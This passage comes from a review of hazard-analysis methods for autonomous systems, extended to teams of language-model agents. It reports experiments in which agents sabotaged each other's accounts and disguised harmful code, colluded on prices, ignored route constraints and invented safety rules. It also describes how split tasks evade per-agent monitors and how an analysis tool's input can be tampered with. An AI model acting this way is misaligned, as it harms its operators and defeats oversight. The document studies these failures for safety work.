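The study's boundary matters more for emergent hazards than either total. Becker and colleagues assumed that the steering and braking systems worked properly, and covered those systems in separate reports. They also left out faults in other functions, such as automatic lane changing, that might send the lane-centring system a wrong request. A dangerous interaction between lane centring and lane changing would therefore fall outside the study, however many causal factors it listed.

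### Would other analysts find the same hazards?

To measure coverage, we would need to know how many hazards exist, including those nobody has found. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that nobody can verify this number before a system goes into use, because some failures only become apparent through accidents.

A controlled test could avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers could plant known hazards in a design, including some emergent ones, and randomly assign analysts of similar experience to HAZOP or STPA. Both groups would have the same number of hours, and a third group would score their hazard lists without knowing which method had produced them. Becker and colleagues, who were not attempting such a test, applied both methods themselves and combined what they found.

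Two separate analyses can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, through a calculation that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the others, its 25 are half the total, and the design has about 20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50 hazards. Together the teams have found 35, so they have missed about 15.

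The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, as emergent ones are likely to be. For the robotic walking frame, HAZOP–UML's 16 hazards included all six from the workshop, so the formula gives a total of 6 × 16 ÷ 6 = 16, which would mean that HAZOP–UML missed none. More likely, the workshop found the obvious hazards, so its overlap with the longer list is weak evidence of how many obscure ones both methods missed.

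Two sources discuss how much analysts agree, but neither measures whether analysts working separately find the same hazards. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will build five different fault trees. This is plausible, since they would choose different levels of detail, but Siddique cites no experiment, and five different trees could still contain the same hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% agreement between two engineers who independently reviewed the same 3,000 entries from car safety analyses. These engineers were checking hazards already listed by others, and they might agree that a hazard is real even if neither would have thought of it alone.

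Downes (2013) studied the analysts more directly in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University. Downes gave people with relevant expertise a questionnaire that showed how a simulated system behaved. From their answers, Downes argues that the quality of an analysis depends on the participants' experience, and that information from a simulation might partly make up for inexperience.

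### Tracing faults from one system to another

One remedy is to keep analyzing each system separately and connect the results afterwards. For interface hazards, an analyst can apply guidewords to each system's inputs and outputs and note which bad inputs lead to bad outputs or to an accident. A computer can then search for chains in which one system's bad output becomes the next one's bad input, so no single person has to understand the whole team.

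Ali and Punnekkat, in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, tried a related method, CompHAT (Composite Hazard Analysis Technique), on an underground mine. Autonomous machines carry ore through a tunnel that people also drive through. A traffic management system assigns the missions, and a safety controller can order an emergency stop. The analysts first study each system with fault trees, event trees (which start with a failure and follow its possible outcomes) or failure mode analysis. A software tool then looks for three kinds of link between the results:

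- Influence: a fault in one system affects another.
- Overlap: faults in different systems have the same consequence.
- Countermeasure: a safeguard against a fault in one system also works against a fault in another.

The output is a graph that analysts can follow in either direction. In one chain, the traffic management system's out-of-date software fails, and the autonomous machines lose contact with the system and may then collide. In another, an incorrect command from the traffic system can send a driver into the autonomous zone and make the machines there misbehave, so both sides of a possible collision have the same cause.

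The graph also lists the emergency stop as a safeguard against collisions for both kinds of vehicle. But Ali and Punnekkat explain elsewhere in the study that the safety controller can't send the stop command to machines that have lost contact. Losing contact therefore both creates the danger and disables the safeguard, much as it did in the storage yard. An analyst who saw only a countermeasure link on the graph might overestimate how much protection the emergency stop provides.

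Ali and Punnekkat call the results strong evidence that the tool can identify faults between systems. The two scenarios show that it can trace faults, but the individual analyses had to include those faults first. Ali and Punnekkat did not compare the tool with another method. It accepts only the three types of analysis mentioned above, so a team with a HAZOP worksheet would have to convert it. The tool may also have no fault to trace if two rules conflict while every part is working.

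### A fixed vocabulary for hazards

Adach and colleagues describe hazards using an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relationships between them. Their Hazard Ontology has 11 concepts and 14 relationships. To describe a hazard, the analyst has to name the objects involved, the role each one plays, the weakness that sets events off, the triggering event, the harm and the victim. An empty entry shows where the description is incomplete.

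They applied it to three scenarios at a quarry, one for each category of emergent hazard:

| Category they assign | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Interoperability | An operator cannot update a wheel loader, which sends out-of-date data; a dump truck hits it |
| Integration (proximity) | In bad weather a dump truck fails to detect an operator nearby and injures that person |
| Reconfiguration | A dump truck loses its Wi-Fi signal and nobody can control it remotely; an excavator collides with it |

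Two of the labels fit loosely. The wheel loader is malfunctioning and passes bad data over a designed link, which looks more like an interface hazard than a misunderstanding between two working machines. The dump truck that loses its signal has an ordinary communication failure, unless we count every lost link as a change in the team. The labels affect the choice of remedy, because an agreed data format would help with a misunderstanding but wouldn't repair the loader.

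Adach and colleagues say they might have overlooked such hazards without the ontology. Their procedure doesn't test this, because it starts by taking concepts from scenarios that already contain an accident. It demonstrates a consistent way to record a hazard and its causes, which has some value for teams whose members use words differently. Adach and colleagues warn, however, that the method produces a vast amount of data and requires a good understanding of the field. They plan to add security concepts, which the present version lacks.

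### Joining judgement to simulation

A simulation can combine events that no analyst thought of combining. Downes's thesis uses one to improve a HAZOP. The study group states its beliefs about which causes lead to which effects. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs a model of the system many times with random variations, and its results are used to update those beliefs.

For example, suppose a group believes that a lost radio link leads to a dangerously close pass once in 100 cases, and gives that belief the same weight as 100 simulated runs. If the simulation then produces 50 close passes in 1,000 runs, the combined estimate is (1 + 50) ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 4.6%. This is much higher than the group's original 1%, but slightly below the simulated rate of 5% because the group's belief still counts.

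Downes also uses the Lyapunov exponent as a sign of possible emergent behaviour. It measures how fast two runs with almost identical starting points move apart. If the initial difference is d, the difference after t seconds is roughly d × e^(λt), where λ is the exponent. When λ is 0.1 per second, a difference of one metre grows to about 20 metres in half a minute. When λ is negative, the difference shrinks. A positive value means that small changes in the starting conditions can have large effects, so a few test runs won't represent the system well.

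Sensitivity and danger are different, however. Two drones that always fly home at the same height will predictably meet. The entrained aircraft were also in danger because they settled into a steady pattern. A positive exponent is a good reason to run more simulations in that region, but the safety check is still needed when the exponent is negative.

Ali and Punnekkat describe SimHAZAN, a method by Alexander and colleagues that simulates a group of agents, makes some of them behave abnormally, and uses machine learning to search the logs for the causes of accidents. They note that its developers applied it only to a small example, which leaves open whether it works on large systems.

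None of these random methods represents an adversary well, because an intruder can choose when to jam a link. For the storage yard, the computer should search for the timing that brings the drones closest together, since the average over all timings is of little use.

### Testing a trained policy

Some agents learn their behavior through reinforcement learning, so they have no written rules for an analyst to study. They learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the result is a policy that links what they sense to what they do. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to such policies. Analysts divide the mission into phases, identify how the agent's actions in each phase could be unsafe, and then disturb the agent in simulation to see which of those unsafe actions occur.

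This method was tried on one simulated delivery drone in a forest, with no team and no adversary. The drone was trained for 20 million time steps and tested on how well it flew around a tree.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The drone usually failed by turning too little or too much, rather than by not reacting. The strongest wind was faster than the drone's speed limit of 15 metres per second, so better training might not have prevented all the failures in that wind.

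Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, but their results support a more cautious conclusion. The drone succeeded in all 20 calm-air runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In those runs, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres their safety constraint required. They changed the reward and added training in wind, but left the results for later work.

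The study varied wind and tree clusters but reports no result for both together, so it has the same one-at-a-time problem. The method covers eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow controls and fog. Five levels of each would give 390,625 combinations for a single drone, so the researchers propose concentrating on the most important regions of that space. They acknowledge that this may miss rare cases and does not guarantee completeness. Tests for a team would also have to vary the behavior of the other drones, which may have their own learned policies.

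### Language models as assistants

Language models can produce more suggestions with less effort. The 2023 experiment *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* put 78 STPA questions about a water heater to ChatGPT. Two analysts found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. Quality fell as the heater became more complex. Five of six answers about the simplest version contained something useful, compared with 25 of 44 about the most complex.

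One of the mistakes is relevant to emergent hazards because ChatGPT described each part of the system reasonably well but missed how one part affected another. It correctly answered that opening the inflow valve early would not overheat the water, but added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank. In fact, the incoming water can cool the tank.

That system is old, but later studies also found that language models produce plausible analyses that are often unsound. Siddique cites a study of four models in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios were valid, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

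Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of their car safety cases. All the cases concern the same malfunction, in which a car accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the hazardous event, identify the people at risk, and rate how serious the risk was.

The models almost always identified the right people, but their descriptions linked the malfunction poorly to the particular road, weather and traffic. The best average score for this was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out the circumstances that made an event dangerous. They were also weak at assigning the official risk level, with a best score of 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

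Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. They put 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the category that needs none, compared with 14.9% when they weren't asked for their reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what an assistant can do. The test also provides little evidence about how well models discover hazards, because the question gave them the malfunction and the general hazard. It involved single cars, with no adversary.

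Siddique's main concern is how AI drafts affect the engineers who read them, and a better model wouldn't remove it. A draft may frame how engineers think, and they may spend their time checking it instead of looking for hazards it missed. They may also doubt a hazard that only they have noticed, and managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If three of them each left engineers with 80% of their ability to find further hazards, about 51% would remain. Siddique's own figures, such as 60% to 70% of effort spent on checking, are estimates, and the theory has not been tested directly on hazard analysis.

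Siddique's practical advice is sensible even if the numbers are wrong. Siddique recommends either that people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges their lists, or that people finish their own analysis before asking the AI what they missed. Separate lists also let analysts count the hazards that both found, although a model trained on the same textbooks the engineers studied may miss the same hazards they do.

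An AI tool used for hazard analysis can itself be attacked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and the people and software around it. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, results from different model versions in the same analysis, and tampering with the system description to steer the conclusions. An adversary might find it easier to change one line of a drone team's system description than to attack the drones.

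### Can guidewords reveal emergence at all?

Adach and colleagues argue that checking each system separately cannot guarantee the safety of the whole. Guideword analysis has a more basic limitation, because analysts use guidewords to look for departures from a design intent. Nobody may have written an intent for two aircraft that happen to fly side by side, or for the shape a swarm takes, and adding more guidewords won't supply one.

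Downes's work suggests that guidewords can help find an emergent hazard without revealing it themselves. They can supply deviations, such as a lost link, a late reply or a wrong distance, which a simulation then combines with the agents' rules. In the storage yard, the guideword "No" produces the lost link. A simulation that contains both automatic rules would then bring the drones together at 50 metres, even if none of the analysts had compared the rules.

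Computers can also work through far more cases than a committee can. Suppose each simulated run of the yard takes one second, and each case needs 1,000 runs with different starting positions. Testing the 420 single deviations would take one processor about five days. Testing every pair of deviations would take it nearly three years, but 1,000 processors could finish in about a day.

I would not push this reply too far, an engineer might say, because a simulation contains only the effects that somebody built into it.

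If the model gives every drone the others' true positions at all times, the radio failure does no harm and the collision never appears. If it leaves out the airflow from the rotors, it can't show one drone's airflow disturbing another, however many times the group runs it. The group can help find such gaps by applying guidewords to the model's assumptions. For example, "No + position report" is a good test of whether the simulated drones depend on their radios.

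The analyst also has to define which conditions count as dangerous in the simulation. Downes and Chung noticed the entrained aircraft because they measured the distance between the aircraft. If they had checked only for broken rules, the run would have passed. Their example is also a reason to begin with runs that contain no deviations, since a simulation that starts only from worksheet rows could miss a hazard that arises when everything works as intended.

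## Do the methods carry over to teams of language-model agents?

A simulation of drones can include their automatic rules because people wrote those rules down. A language-model agent consists of a model and software that lets it plan a step, act with tools such as a file editor, observe the result and plan again. Most of the agent's behavior comes from what the model learned from huge amounts of text, rather than from written rules.

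Language-model agents already work in large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 of them at the AI company Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. They gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 results from an earlier proof, then left it to organise itself. The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work in a shared database.

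An analyst can still ask what happens if a helper never receives its task or receives only part of it. The hard part is deciding what counts as a task, a role or a complete message.

### What differs from robots

Language-model agents send each other messages in free text. Patrol drone B could reject an incomplete order because its software required every order to include a height. Free text has no required fields, so a summary may look complete even when it lacks its most important warning. Free text also makes it harder to tell information from commands. If one agent writes "the old files are safe to delete", another may read that as a fact, a suggestion or an order.

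Roles are less fixed too. A drone without a heat camera can't search for body heat, but a language-model agent can switch from testing to programming within a minute. If it repairs a fault that it found, it may end up reviewing its own work. The guideword "As well as" fits this deviation, provided the analyst looks at what the agents do rather than at their job titles, which may mean little. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked teams of agents to build a fantasy game. The games were all bad, and it made little difference whether a team formed its own groups, had prescribed roles or had a chief executive.

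The same model may fill every role in a team. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their copy of the project. Duplicate names are a nuisance, but the tendency to make the same choices also weakens any safeguard that relies on a second opinion, because a reviewer built on the same model as the author may overlook the same mistake.

Finally, the design intent is often a loosely worded instruction. Anthropic gives the example "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size and the budget. An agent could follow this instruction and still fail the user by buying expensive shoes in the wrong size. The analyst therefore has to write down the unstated conditions before applying any guideword. The Fermat project was unusually easy in this respect because a computer could check every step of the proof.

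Grouping similar agents makes a large team easier to analyse. With three attributes and seven guidewords, treating 1,000 agents separately would give 20,979,000 prompts. But the helpers all start alike, so the analyst can group the parts into four kinds: lead, helper, database and code store. These have 12 directed interactions, or 13 with the effect of one helper on another, and the 13 interactions give 273 prompts. The analyst then has to ask separately what happens when hundreds of helpers deviate in the same way at once.

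### Six failure modes inside one organisation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for organisations that run such teams. It assumes that one organisation controls how every agent is set up. It mentions a personnel agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with an IT agent, which grants access to computers, and a finance agent, which sets up pay. The table adds invented failures to that example, along with the guidewords that might prompt an analyst to think of them.

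| Failure mode | Example | Guideword that might prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures: one agent's errors spread and grow | The personnel agent misreads a start date, and the other two plan around it | Other than + content |
| Communication failures: agents misread or lose information, or talk in circles | The IT and finance agents keep asking each other for confirmation | Part of + content; More + message |
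| Monoculture collapse: similar models fail on the same input | All three misunderstand the same unusual contract | None directly |
| Conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors | The finance agent doubts the salary but accepts it because the others have | No + objection, if objecting is on the task list |
| Deficient theory of mind: an agent wrongly assumes what another knows or wants | The personnel agent assumes the IT agent knows that the employee works abroad | No + message, if somebody has listed the message |
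| Mixed motives: each agent's sensible goal produces a poor joint result | The IT agent saves money on software licences, so the employee cannot start work | None directly |

Guidewords work best on the first two rows, where something passed between agents arrives wrong. Monoculture has no obvious row because each agent's failure looks like an ordinary mistake, and the danger comes from all the agents making the same mistake together. Mixed motives are even harder to find with guidewords, since each agent achieves its own design intent.

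Reid and colleagues recommend studying these failures through simulations, records of real use, comparison with a baseline, tests of individual abilities, and red teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. An organisation should test in stages and increase its exposure to possible harm gradually. It should also combine different kinds of evidence, because a test may not measure what it seems to. For example, a team of agents that processes 100 invented employees correctly might still fail with a real employee who has two jobs and a visa.

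These techniques and a guideword study could complement each other. Analysts use the worksheet to record consequences and actions, which the 2025 guidance leaves to each organisation, while the tests could show how often a suspected deviation occurs. Neither approach includes an adversary by itself. Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial settings and concentrate on unreliable agents more than deceptive ones. Their red teaming can reveal a weakness, but the six failure modes don't describe an opponent who plans to exploit it.

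### Agents from different organisations

The institute's next report deals with agents that belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide deployments into three tiers:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations use a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
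- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure, with no central authority.

Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures at the federated tier. A buyer's agent tries to get a low price and a supplier's agent a high one, so their goals conflict even if both obey the rules. In open environments, an organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

The 2026 report does not examine failures in which the person or organisation behind an agent breaks the agreed rules. It covers a supplier whose agent bargains hard, but not one who joins the marketplace to defraud the others. An analyst who follows these tiers therefore needs to add the fraudulent supplier as an adversary, with a motive, access and capabilities.

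The tiers do help with the worksheet's "Action" column. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk, and an action is useful only if someone can carry it out. For example, a company can order its own agents to confirm every purchase, but it can't make a supplier's agent do the same.

Different interests can cause trouble even in everyday tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the computing budget. Preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with the food order, and an analyst might propose the same safeguard after applying the guideword "Early" to the order.

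### Miscoordination

Researchers who study groups of AI agents distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation), Anderson warns that measures against one of these can make another worse. The three categories are also a useful test of guidewords, because Anthropic has published experiments that show each of them.

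In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to fit their actions together. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a computer system of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted. "More + message" leads an analyst to this hazard if the analyst imagines all the agents sending more messages, not just one.

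In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

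Applying the guideword "Part of" to a message would lead an analyst to ask what happens if an agent shares only some of its facts. The analyst would miss the case in which the agent mentions the decisive fact and the others ignore it, because that message is complete and on time. To find that case, the analyst has to treat the weight an agent gives a message as an attribute and apply "Less" to it.

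Better models reduce some of these failures. As teams in the game experiment grew from 10 agents to 80, two older models merged a shrinking share of their proposed code changes into the finished product. Newer models merged most of theirs, though several did so mainly by having agents work in separate files. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems concluded that better models alone would not eliminate all 14 failure modes it found. Both findings can be true because a better agent can still receive a badly divided task.

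### Conflict

Agents are in conflict when their goals cannot all be met. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one program into three programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

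A guideword study could find the start of this conflict. "As well as + task" suggests that two agents may have the same program to translate, and "Reverse + task" suggests that one may undo another's work. The study group would probably record the consequence as wasted effort and recommend a list of who is working on what. It would be less likely to predict sabotage, because none of the three instructions mentions the other agents.

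The security guidewords reveal more here. "As well as + capability" prompts analysts to consider what else an agent could do, and each agent had enough control over the shared machine to lock the others out. Removing that control would limit the damage whatever the agents intended. The experiment also makes the usual distinction between team and adversary less clear, since each agent came to treat its teammates as opponents although nobody outside had interfered.

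The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. An organisation that rates the likelihood of such a conflict in its worksheet therefore needs to review that rating whenever it changes the model, even if nothing else in the design changes.

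### Collusion

Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge don't want. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

"As well as + message" would lead the analyst to ask what else the agents might send, and so to consider the private agreement. It would not reveal the matching of public prices, because each offer is a legitimate message with a legitimate price, sent at the proper time to the proper place. The analyst can identify that deviation only if somebody has written a design intent for the market as a whole, such as "the sellers compete on price". The analyst can then apply "No" to the competition and ask how the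 agents might stop competing without talking.

That approach needs an intent for every relationship in which the designers want independence. For example, reviewers should reach their own verdicts, and a monitor should not cooperate with the agents it watches. These intents are easy to forget because diagrams usually show how agents interact, not where they should stay independent. Anderson describes recent incidents in which agents that should have worked separately coordinated through channels nobody had meant them to use. Some details of those incidents are still uncertain, and Anderson calls part of the interpretation speculative. Anderson recommends monitors built on a different family of models.

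### How far to trust a teammate

Anthropic also tested agents that had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent did not know that any scout might be unreliable, but it could notice that the reports contradicted each other. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

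Applying "other than" to content easily identifies the false report as a hazard, but the repair is less obvious. Making agents more suspicious of a lone report may also make them ignore the one teammate who knows the decisive fact about a job candidate. The group has to analyse the repair before adopting it, as with the patrol team's new return height. The liar followed a script, like the attacker in the convoy simulation, so it could not save its lies for when they would do the most damage.

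### Drone agents with conflicting roles

Language-model agents can also control aircraft, at least in simulation. Volkova's abstract for the MODSIM World 2026 conference, *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, describes a reconnaissance mission with three agents. The Pilot flies the drone, the Navigator handles constraints such as unsafe areas, and the Photographer has to capture certain images.

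Agents failed in two ways without being instructed to behave badly. In "over-optimization", they chose an efficient but unsafe route and ignored the Navigator's constraints. In "passive-aggressive compliance", they followed the route but positioned themselves so that a teammate could not do its job, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist.

"No + constraint" covers the unsafe route. The other failure is harder to find because the agent obeys its order. "Part of + task" might reveal it if the task is written as "follow the route so that the Photographer can take the pictures", but not if it is written as just "follow the route". "Other than" covers an invented safety rule when applied to the reason for a decision, an attribute that a drone with fixed rules doesn't have. This failure deserves its own row because a human supervisor is likely to accept a safety reason without checking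 it.

In preliminary results for the model Gemma-4, Volkova found that the drone's fuel level reduced the risk of missed anomalies by 160.7% and raised the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. A rate can't fall by more than 100%, so the first figure must use some other scale, which the abstract doesn't explain. The abstract also gives no count of the two failures, so they are best treated as possible hazards of unknown frequency.

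### Safeguards around the mathematics team

The Fermat team worked under several layers of protection. According to Martin, each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic used several layers because, in its view, no single one can contain a team of agents.

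Those layers are parts of the design, so an analyst can apply guidewords to them as well.

| Deviation | Question for the designers |
|---|---|
| Late + review | How much can the team do before the offline monitor reports a problem? |
| Part of + check | Could several agents each run a harmless command that is harmful in combination? |
| As well as + database | Could a false note in the shared database mislead hundreds of helpers? |
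| No + classifier | Do commands stop or go ahead if the classifier fails? |

Anderson describes a precedent for the second question, in which attackers split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and gave them to separate agents. A monitor that examines each agent alone can approve every piece. The Fermat team's isolation would make such an attack from outside much harder, but one helper's mistake could still reach another through the database.

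### Adapting STPA to AI systems

Work on STPA in this field has gone further than work on guidewords. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps STPA's steps but adapts them to AI. People often disagree about what counts as harm from AI, so the analyst asks what each affected group values. The control structure covers the system's development as well as its use, and may include the people who collect the data, company executives and regulators. When looking for causes, the analyst must consider false beliefs about what the AI can do, which are more likely when nobody can see how a model reaches its output.

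In the Fermat project, for example, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue. Sending such a reminder while helpers are overwriting each other's correct proofs might be an unsafe control action. The reminder is harmless in most circumstances, so a list of faulty messages would probably omit it.

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE through three cases: a system that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and text-to-image tools. They conclude that the method helps analysts find hazards that build up from separate small problems, consider social causes, identify who could prevent each harm, and continue monitoring. The cases cover very different kinds of AI, but none is a team of agents. An analyst would have to combine PHASE with something like Kopeikin's extension to examine what several agents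 do at once.

Three other papers are closely related. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system that contains language models, using a checklist much like STPA's usual four kinds of unsafe control action. Its example involves data scientists modifying the models, not agents talking to each other. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) tries three systems-safety methods on a single coding agent inside an AI company, taking each analysis only as far as public information allows. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a possible cause in which an agent starts learning from agents in other systems.

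### What people have tried and what they have proposed

Searches of the web and a preprint archive in December 2026 found no published guideword study of a team of language-model agents. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents the nearest guideword method, but it examines learned components in one vehicle. Studies such as *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) use language models to carry out a HAZOP on other systems. Agentology offers only a way to draw mixed groups of agents.

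| Work | What exists | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Experiments | Teams of language-model agents |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Experiments | Agents that serve different users |
| Volkova | Early simulation results | Three agents on a drone mission |
| Martin | A working team with safeguards | 1,000 agents on a mathematical proof |
| Rismani and colleagues | STPA case studies and a guideline | Three AI systems, none of them a team |
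| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Guidance | Teams inside one organisation |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Guidance | Agents within and across organisations |

The guideword entries in this field, including those above for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, are therefore proposals. They were also chosen with hindsight, and it is easy to choose a guideword for a failure that somebody has already described.

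A controlled test like the one suggested for HAZOP and STPA would be easier to run here, because researchers wouldn't have to plant hazards in the design. Analysts could work from the instructions and tools of the three translating agents, some with guidewords and some without. Researchers could then run the team 120 times and check which of the resulting failures each group had predicted. If both groups predicted the duplicated work and neither predicted the disguised code, the guidewords would have added little where analysts most needed help.
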